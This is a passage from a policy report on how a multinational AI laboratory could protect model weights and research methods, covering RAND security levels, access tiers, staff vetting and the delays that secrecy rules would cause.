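Findings about dangerous capabilities may be the hardest to handle. Suppose the laboratory's model discovers a flaw in software used by hospitals in every member country. All the members want to repair it, but one member's intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Individual governments already face this choice. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), mentions that the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose or exploit an unknown flaw, and that Chinese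 law requires people to report such flaws to the state before they tell the software's maker. The laboratory's members would need to agree on a rule before the first serious finding, because knowledge of a flaw can't be taken back once it has been shared with a government.

### Why weights can stay on one site

Researchers, like outside users, can do much of their work without having a copy of a model's weights, by sending questions or training jobs to the computers that store them. The laboratory can therefore keep the weights in one guarded building and let only a few people handle them directly.

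It can also limit how fast data leaves the building. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to be physical, so that a thief could not extract the weights even if the other defences failed. If the weights filled 2,000 gigabytes and the connection let out 10 gigabytes a day (both invented numbers), an intruder would need 200 days to copy them, which would give security staff a good chance of noticing.

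This limit does almost nothing to protect research secrets, because a valuable method may fit into a few sentences. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Researchers also need to know the methods in order to improve them, so the knowledge spreads into code, messages, slides and notes. The laboratory can keep it in fewer places but may be unable to isolate it completely.

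The report draws on 20 specialists and lists 44 ways to steal such secrets. The specialists worried most about people, including staff who say too much at a conference or a party without meaning any harm. Deliberate recruitment is also easier than it sounds because, as RAND explains, a spy can lie about whom she works for and what she wants. An employee who thinks AI research should be more open may agree to help someone who claims to share that view.

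In a joint laboratory, some people would also be entitled to take knowledge away. A government may join so that an engineer it sends for three years can bring what she learns back to a national laboratory. The members would have to agree in advance which methods she may use at home, teach to colleagues or take to a private company. South Korea and Indonesia disagreed about the limits of a similar right in the KF-21 project. The alleged theft there involved files, which are easier to trace than ideas.

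### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attack that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
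| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The report defines an SL4 system as one that can likely stop most of the attacks in its category, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop most of the attacks in its own. A laboratory that trained leading models for several governments would probably attract the two strongest kinds of attacker.

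Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to research secrets. A laboratory could protect its weights and its methods at different levels, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for methods. The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, such as encryption and careful control of passwords. The rules begin to interfere with the work at SL3, where the laboratory divides its research into formal compartments, so that each person learns only part of it, and forbids staff to use their own devices for research.

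At SL4, staff handle research secrets on networks with no outside connection, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Staff must report certain personal relationships, submit publications for review and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They can work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. At SL5, they cannot work remotely at all and might have to live on site.

No one at SL5 may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This rule could damage the research most, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The travel rules would also be especially awkward for a joint laboratory, because its foreign staff would want to visit their families and its member governments would expect to be briefed.

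Under SL5 as Thiergart and colleagues describe it, the laboratory would keep weights in enclaves that run only tested and approved code, inside a larger network with no link to the outside world. The buildings would follow American standards for rooms that hold the most secret intelligence, with shielded walls and normally no windows. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

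Each enclave must be in a single building. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks or similar media, because it is uncertain whether long-distance lines can be secured against the strongest states. These rules might make it impossible to train one model across several countries. ITER's members could each build their parts of the reactor at home, but the members of an SL5 laboratory might have to let one country host all the training. The others could still have research offices, since the larger network may cover several sites.

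The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A joint laboratory would have help from several governments, but each would have to trust the others' vetting, as the Americans trusted Britain's vetting of Fuchs, or insist on seeing the evidence.

### What the upper levels cost, and who has reached them

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres themselves. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028 without special protection, so the extra cost of SL5 could be anything from a modest share of the total to most of it.

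The loss of productivity is no easier to measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to change fundamentally how an organisation works, but they give no figure. The specialists they consulted were divided over such measures, though most on both sides accepted that the security need was real and that the measures would be highly disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular organisation's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

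AI companies do not publish their security levels. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would not meet even SL2. Nevo wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, though the company may have changed its plans since.

The non-profit group behind the draft standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. It is therefore unlikely that any leading company had reached SL5 by March 2026, but it is unclear which lower levels they had reached.

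Most of this evidence comes from a few related sources. Nevo worked on both RAND reports, and Thiergart and colleagues took their security levels from the first, so the sources' broad agreement about what SL5 requires is not independent confirmation. Nobody has yet tested the full set of measures at a working AI laboratory.

### Who gets access under the proposals

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The founding members would be EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership tiers could let others join later without giving all of them access to sensitive technology.

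The laboratory would divide its research into two security tiers. Universities and companies across Europe could take part in the lower tier. Permanent teams at a central site would do nearly all the upper-tier work, and only the most trusted partners would get what the proposal calls "keys to the vault". A government that paid for the laboratory but had no one in the upper tier would be in much the same position as an F-35 partner without the source code.

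The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models. It would license riskier ones to qualified firms in return for funding, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them without receiving a copy. A board of member governments would approve major decisions about release, possibly with votes weighted by each country's investment.

These terms cover model weights more clearly than methods. After five to seven years, a research programme would typically publish its main results or license them to partner and spin-off companies. Each licensed company would be another site that the laboratory had to trust to protect its models. The programme's engineers might then join those companies, taking with them knowledge that the licences did not cover.

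Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would pool computing power, data and researchers to compete with the United States and China. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than those two. That figure may include many who now work for American companies. If they joined the partnership, some would still be bound by confidentiality agreements with their former employers, which would limit what they could share.

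The partnership would guarantee its members access to AI, which might mean a promise to answer their queries or a copy of the weights in each member's own data centre. Abecassis and colleagues object to American models partly because a supplier can cut off access. If the only copy of the weights were in France, for instance, the other members would face a similar risk, though they would at least share in governing the laboratory.

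They also want to combine computing power in several countries, including public supercomputers in Germany and France, and five planned European centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each. This would be difficult under the draft SL5 standard, which keeps each enclave in one building. The partnership could train its most sensitive models at a single centre and use the others for less sensitive work, or accept weaker security.

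A more open proposal is the "Airbus for AI", which Public AI (2025) describes as an international, public-private laboratory built on open infrastructure. If the laboratory published its weights, its members would not have to argue over who could hold a copy, but they could no longer withhold a dangerous model from anyone. They might still argue over methods. Özcan and colleagues note that developers often call a model open when they have published its weights but not the training data or code. A member could then download the model without learning how to train another.

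The right terms depend partly on why governments set up the laboratory. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of the Centre for International Governance Innovation wrote a paper on the design of a joint laboratory. According to PYMNTS, the paper starts from the risks of highly advanced AI. A laboratory meant to contain those risks has reason to keep its model weights on one site and limit how many people learn its methods. If the main aim is to make members independent of American suppliers, the case for giving each member a copy of the weights is stronger.

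### Four tiers of access to a model

The members could agree on four kinds of access to each model.

| Tier | What a member can do | What it could take away | How it still depends on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only | Send questions and receive answers | The answers, which may help it train an imitation | The laboratory can end access |
| Supervised testing | Test the model on the laboratory's computers, with some safeguards removed | Findings about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | The laboratory sets the time, the version and the conditions |
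| On-site research | Send staff to help train and improve models | Research methods, in the heads of its staff | Its staff need the laboratory's computers and permission to use what they learn |
| Custody of a copy | Run and alter the model on its own computers | The whole model | It needs the laboratory for newer models |

Companies and official testers had the first two kinds of access to Mythos. The last two kinds give different advantages. A government with custody of the weights may not know how to train a better model, while one with researchers on site may learn how to train the next model without having a copy of the current one. The members would therefore need separate rules for weights and for methods.

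Each member that holds a copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft for the others. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of theft in a given year, going from one site to five would raise the chance of at least one theft that year from 2 to 9.6 per cent. A careless site would raise it further. Members would have good reason to inspect each other's sites before anyone received a copy.

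Encryption could reduce this risk. A member might store an encrypted copy of the weights that opens only when three of five members supply their keys. Someone who stole the file could not run the model, and the host country could not cut off the others on its own. But the member would need two partners to agree before using its copy, and once it decrypted the weights, it would have to protect them like any others. Thiergart and colleagues suggest dividing keys among staff in a similar way for sensitive operations on weights.

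The laboratory could also vary access by model. Every member might receive a copy of last year's model but use the newest one only through the laboratory's computers. A member that lost access to the newest model would still have the older one, and a thief who broke into a member's data centre would not get the newest.

On-site research is harder to control. The laboratory could make departing researchers wait before joining a competing project. A wait would work best for secrets that soon lose their value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may remain valuable for years. A one-year wait would protect most of the short-lived methods, but few researchers would accept a wait long enough to protect the others.

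## How access rules would slow a joint AI laboratory

Access rules would make a researcher wait before she could start work at the laboratory, and again whenever she wanted to read another team's results, install a program, send a model to another site or publish a paper. Each of these delays has a counterpart in an earlier project, but AI research differs enough from building satellites and fighter aircraft that some would probably be longer and others shorter.

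### Vetting staff

American security clearances give an idea of how long strict vetting can take. At a defence company, a first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. Officials take 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days.

*QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, an official progress report, shows that the government has cut the time for investigating high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, from 157 to 60 days. But a faster investigation helps little when a recruit then waits four months for a decision. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

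Britain's ATAS scheme is the closest precedent, because it also delays foreign researchers before they start. But ATAS officials assess a written application and usually finish within 30 working days, while Top Secret vetting examines a person's life in much more depth. A laboratory with a few hundred staff would have far fewer cases than ATAS, so it could employ enough officials to handle them promptly. But its recruits would come from several countries, and the officials would depend on foreign records, as officials did with Fuchs.

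The laboratory would lose less than eight months of a recruit's work if she could start on something unrestricted. She might still take a job at a private company instead if it offered her one starting the following month.

### Deciding what each member may see

The closest earlier case is the Pentagon's process for reviewing what it may tell allies, which relies heavily on precedent. A laboratory doing new research would have fewer precedents to follow.

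At the Pentagon, several offices can each block a request. The laboratory's members could avoid this by agreeing at the start that the laboratory owns its results and that one office decides who sees them. This would work less well for results that reveal a member's background knowledge. If an American company lent the laboratory a training method, the American government might claim a say over any result that revealed it, just as it would over the bracket whose dimensions reveal the pump's design.

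### Teams that cannot compare failures

AI researchers learn a great deal from failed experiments, which they seldom publish. If two teams in separate compartments try the same bad idea, the laboratory does the same work twice. It may never find out, because someone would have to read both teams' notes.

On the Astro-E2 satellite, the people who fitted the main instrument did not know enough about how its parts worked together, and the instrument failed in orbit. AI teams separated by access rules could make the same kind of mistake, but they could usually repeat the experiment after finding the fault. Separation would therefore be more likely to waste computing time and weeks of work than to ruin a project.

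The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a system called "tenting", in which only staff admitted to a project can see its code and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that people working on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

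Tenting reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times, "you either had everything or nothing", but added that the company later began giving people access to the specific things they needed. These accounts are anonymous and include no estimate of the time lost. Competition for chips may also have contributed, since it can keep teams apart even if they have no secrets from each other. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing credits and access to technology.

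### Working on isolated computers

On a network with no outside connection, a researcher who wants a program released that morning has to request it and wait while security staff check it. F-35 partners face a similar restriction when they prepare mission data, since they can do the work only inside American laboratories. But they work on one kind of file for one aircraft, while AI researchers constantly use new outside software and papers. The laboratory could shorten the wait by keeping checked copies of popular programs inside the network and updating them every week.

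Setting up a leading model on an isolated system can take months, as a recent case at Los Alamos shows. On 30 January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Venado moved to a classified network that year, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the o3 model was running on it. Neither source explains the seven-month gap. Contracts, installation and testing may account for much of it, so seven months is an upper limit on the delay caused by secrecy.

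### Moving weights between sites

*Classified frontier* (2026), a blog post, describes people carrying o3's weights into Los Alamos in cases because the network there had no outside link. The journey probably took less time than getting permission, arranging guards and completing the records.

ITER's members also need paperwork to send sensitive components across borders, and the volume seems to have been manageable. However, ITER needs each magnet delivered only once. An AI laboratory that trained a model at two sites and exchanged a new version every week would have to apply 52 times a year unless it had a standing approval. Theft of a model would also be harder to notice than theft of a magnet, because a thief could copy the disk and leave the original in place.

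### Clearing publications

The 1946 Act kept atomic data secret until officials released it, whereas ITER has to publish its scientific results. An AI laboratory would have more reason than ITER to hold papers back, because a company that reads about a better training method may already have the chips to try it, while a government that reads a useful fusion paper still needs a reactor and many years to exploit it. Reviewing papers before release would also take researchers away from their own work, since they would be best able to judge a new method's value.

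Holding back a paper does not delay the experiments it describes, but the laboratory would lose outside criticism that might have caught a mistake. Recruitment would also be harder, because young researchers who hope for university posts need publications.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the laboratory handles 40 transfers a month. A transfer means giving one method, dataset, result or model to a person or site that did not have it. Officials can approve 70 per cent of transfers in one day by following a precedent. The other 30 per cent need a review. The 70 per cent comes from one official's estimate for American arms sales, and the other numbers are invented.

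If a review takes *R* days, the mean wait is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × *R*. The table also shows the result if precedent covers 95 per cent of transfers.

| Length of a review | Mean wait, 70% precedent | Five transfers in sequence, 70% | Mean wait, 95% precedent | Five transfers in sequence, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3.7 days | 18.5 days | 1.45 days | 7.25 days |
| 30 days | 9.7 days | 48.5 days | 2.45 days | 12.25 days |
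| 90 days | 27.7 days | 138.5 days | 5.45 days | 27.25 days |

If precedent covers 70 per cent of transfers, a project that needs five transfers has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of avoiding review altogether. With 12 new cases a month and 90-day reviews, 36 cases are pending at any time. If precedent covers 95 per cent, the chance of avoiding review rises to 77 per cent and the number of pending cases falls to six.

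Waits vary widely between projects. If reviews take 90 days and precedent covers 70 per cent of transfers, 17 per cent of projects get all five approvals in five days, while 47 per cent wait 183 days or more. If managers know all five transfers in advance and apply for them together, the reviews overlap and the mean wait falls from 138.5 days to 75.

In this example, widening precedent shortens the mean wait more than speeding up reviews does. Cutting reviews from 90 days to 30 reduces the mean wait from 27.7 days to 9.7. Keeping reviews at 90 days but raising the share of routine cases to 95 per cent reduces the mean wait to 5.45 days.

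Waits at a real laboratory might be longer than those in the table, because 70 per cent is probably too high for new research. At 50 per cent, with 90-day reviews, the mean wait would be 45.5 days. The calculation also treats each transfer as independent, but a truly new project might need a review at every step.

How much a 138.5-day wait matters depends on how fast rivals move. If better methods still halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a rival would need about a third less by the end of the wait. The laboratory would fall that far behind only if it made no other progress during the wait.

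### One site and one vetted staff

Many of these transfers would disappear if everyone worked in one place and had the same access. Hoos and Irgens, who help run a confederation of European AI laboratories, want Europe to copy CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and count its single site among its main strengths. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* goes much further, proposing a highly secured international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

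Hoos and Irgens also praise CERN for sending scientists home with what they have learned. At an AI laboratory with secret training methods, that practice would undo much of the protection that a single site provides. Giving all staff full access would also make theft easier, because any one of them could reveal everything.

The other members would also depend on the host, and a recent dispute suggests what that could mean. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's testers did, Stan reported on 25 September in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). As a result, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report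 of 11 October relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

Britain had little to rely on except persuasion because it did not belong to a joint laboratory backed by a treaty. Such a treaty could give members a legal right of access, but the host would still control the building, the electricity and the visas.

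Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also proposes physical safeguards. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members, with half of its data centres in the United States and the rest spread among the other founders. All nine would be able to shut the data centres down. They would also split the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. These safeguards would reduce dependence on the host, but the project would again have several sites, and getting six members to agree could cause delay.

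### Rules agreed before work starts

ITER's American engineers could discuss controlled tritium technology with every member under licences that lasted about ten years. A joint AI laboratory could similarly decide in advance which kinds of results all members may see, and review only a short list of exceptions. This corresponds to the change from 70 to 95 per cent in the example.

The members would have to spend time on these rules before any research began. Suppose that takes an extra 180 days. With 90-day reviews, the change saves about 111 days on each sequence of five transfers, so a project with two consecutive sequences would save about 222 days.

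Choosing the right categories would be harder for an AI laboratory than for ITER, whose members already had a detailed design when they signed their agreement. The laboratory could not list methods that nobody had invented. If its categories were too narrow, most new work would go back to the reviewers, and if they were too broad, members would automatically receive some work that a reviewer would have stopped.

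### Use without possession

Giving every member use-only access would remove most transfers of weights and make theft harder. It would help the researchers less, because they would still need to know how the models work.

This arrangement would make members dependent on others, as the users of Claude Fable 5 discovered in June 2026. The terms could also become stricter. OpenAI says in the security terms for its partnerships with countries that its protections will increase as its models become more capable. That is sensible, but members may find a model harder to access as it becomes more useful to them.

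Some safety tests may not be possible on these terms. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that researchers may need to copy a model to design good tests for it, but that copies could spread the model before anyone has tested it adequately. Members could still misuse the model or train an imitation on its answers.

### Sharing only safety research

Governments that could not agree to build models together might still work together on making them safe. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assessed four areas of safety research against four risks: that working together could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

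| Area | What rivals could share | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner builds in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | Safety procedures, incident reports, common standards for protecting weights | States push standards that favour their own companies |
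| Infrastructure | Software for running tests, shared computers | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful, or tampers with the system |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers, research on making tests reliable | Tests of cyberattacks reveal secrets; methods for getting the best out of a model also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't rule out the other two. Sometimes countries could share only part of the work in an area. For example, they could share the software that runs a test without sharing its questions. One method that testers used to draw out a model's full ability, telling it to "think step by step", also made models better at many tasks, so a rival would want it.

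In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for this kind of sharing by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Some AI safety methods are harder to share without also revealing how to make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, does both.

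These are expert judgements about risk that no experiment has tested. They also concern rivals such as the United States and China, so close allies could probably share more.

Under this remedy, however, members would not get a model and would have to rely on companies for information about the most advanced systems. Chatham House points out that companies will want to keep their data and designs private, and that safety researchers in a separate institution might learn of new problems late. The laboratory's own access rules would cause less delay, but its researchers might spend more time waiting for companies to share information.

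### Full openness

A laboratory that published everything would need no reviews, compartments or couriers. CERN and the French company Mistral plan something similar for particle physics, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. They intend to train a model called Flare on billions of simulated particle collisions, and CERN's chief information officer said the work would produce AI that the whole physics community could share. They have announced no timeline or budget, so it is too early to say whether openness will make the work faster.

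Flare also avoids the hardest problem of open publication, because a model that identifies particles is of little use to an attacker. If a joint laboratory published a model that could break into well-defended computers, criminals and hostile states would get it at the same time as the laboratory's members. Governments would also have less reason to pay for research that their rivals received for free, unless their main aim was to avoid dependence on American companies.

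### Would secrecy make the laboratory unworkable?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that a laboratory with so many rules could compete. Forethought tentatively favours an international project but warns that bureaucracy could make it fall behind, and that more participants could make its secrets harder to protect. Chatham House says some researchers may not want to work for a public body that lags behind the companies. If good researchers stayed away, the laboratory would fall further behind.

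However, private laboratories already restrict what their own staff may know. They have reason to, since a hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023 and learned internal secrets, as GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* recounts. OpenAI has since taken parts of its systems off outside networks, installed fingerprint scanners and introduced "tenting", which limits information about a project to staff cleared for it. According to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI was adding isolated testing environments and monitoring for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. It released the model the following month. The Manhattan Project also compartmentalized its work and still built the bomb quickly.

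Strict internal secrecy is therefore compatible with fast progress, although nobody can say how much faster OpenAI would have moved without it. An OpenAI executive who thinks a researcher needs to see another project can admit her the same day, and the company could relax its all-or-nothing approach without asking anyone else. But an official at a joint laboratory might have to consult several member governments, each with its own view of what the researcher's home country should know. On this evidence, slow decisions by those governments are a greater threat to the laboratory than restricting access between projects.

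Forethought's plan would speed up most decisions by giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes and requiring only a simple majority. But the other members would depend more on the United States and have real influence only over major questions, such as whether to release a model's weights.

The plan would also have members stop training leading models outside the project, which would end competition among them but not with countries that stayed out. The project would then pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If methods keep improving at the rate assumed in the example, the extra computing power in a run three times larger would make up for a research lag of nearly 13 months, far longer than most of the waits in the example. Such a run would cost almost $20 billion, three times the $6.6 billion projected for the leading run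 in 2028 and about half of what the proposed European laboratory would spend in its first three years.
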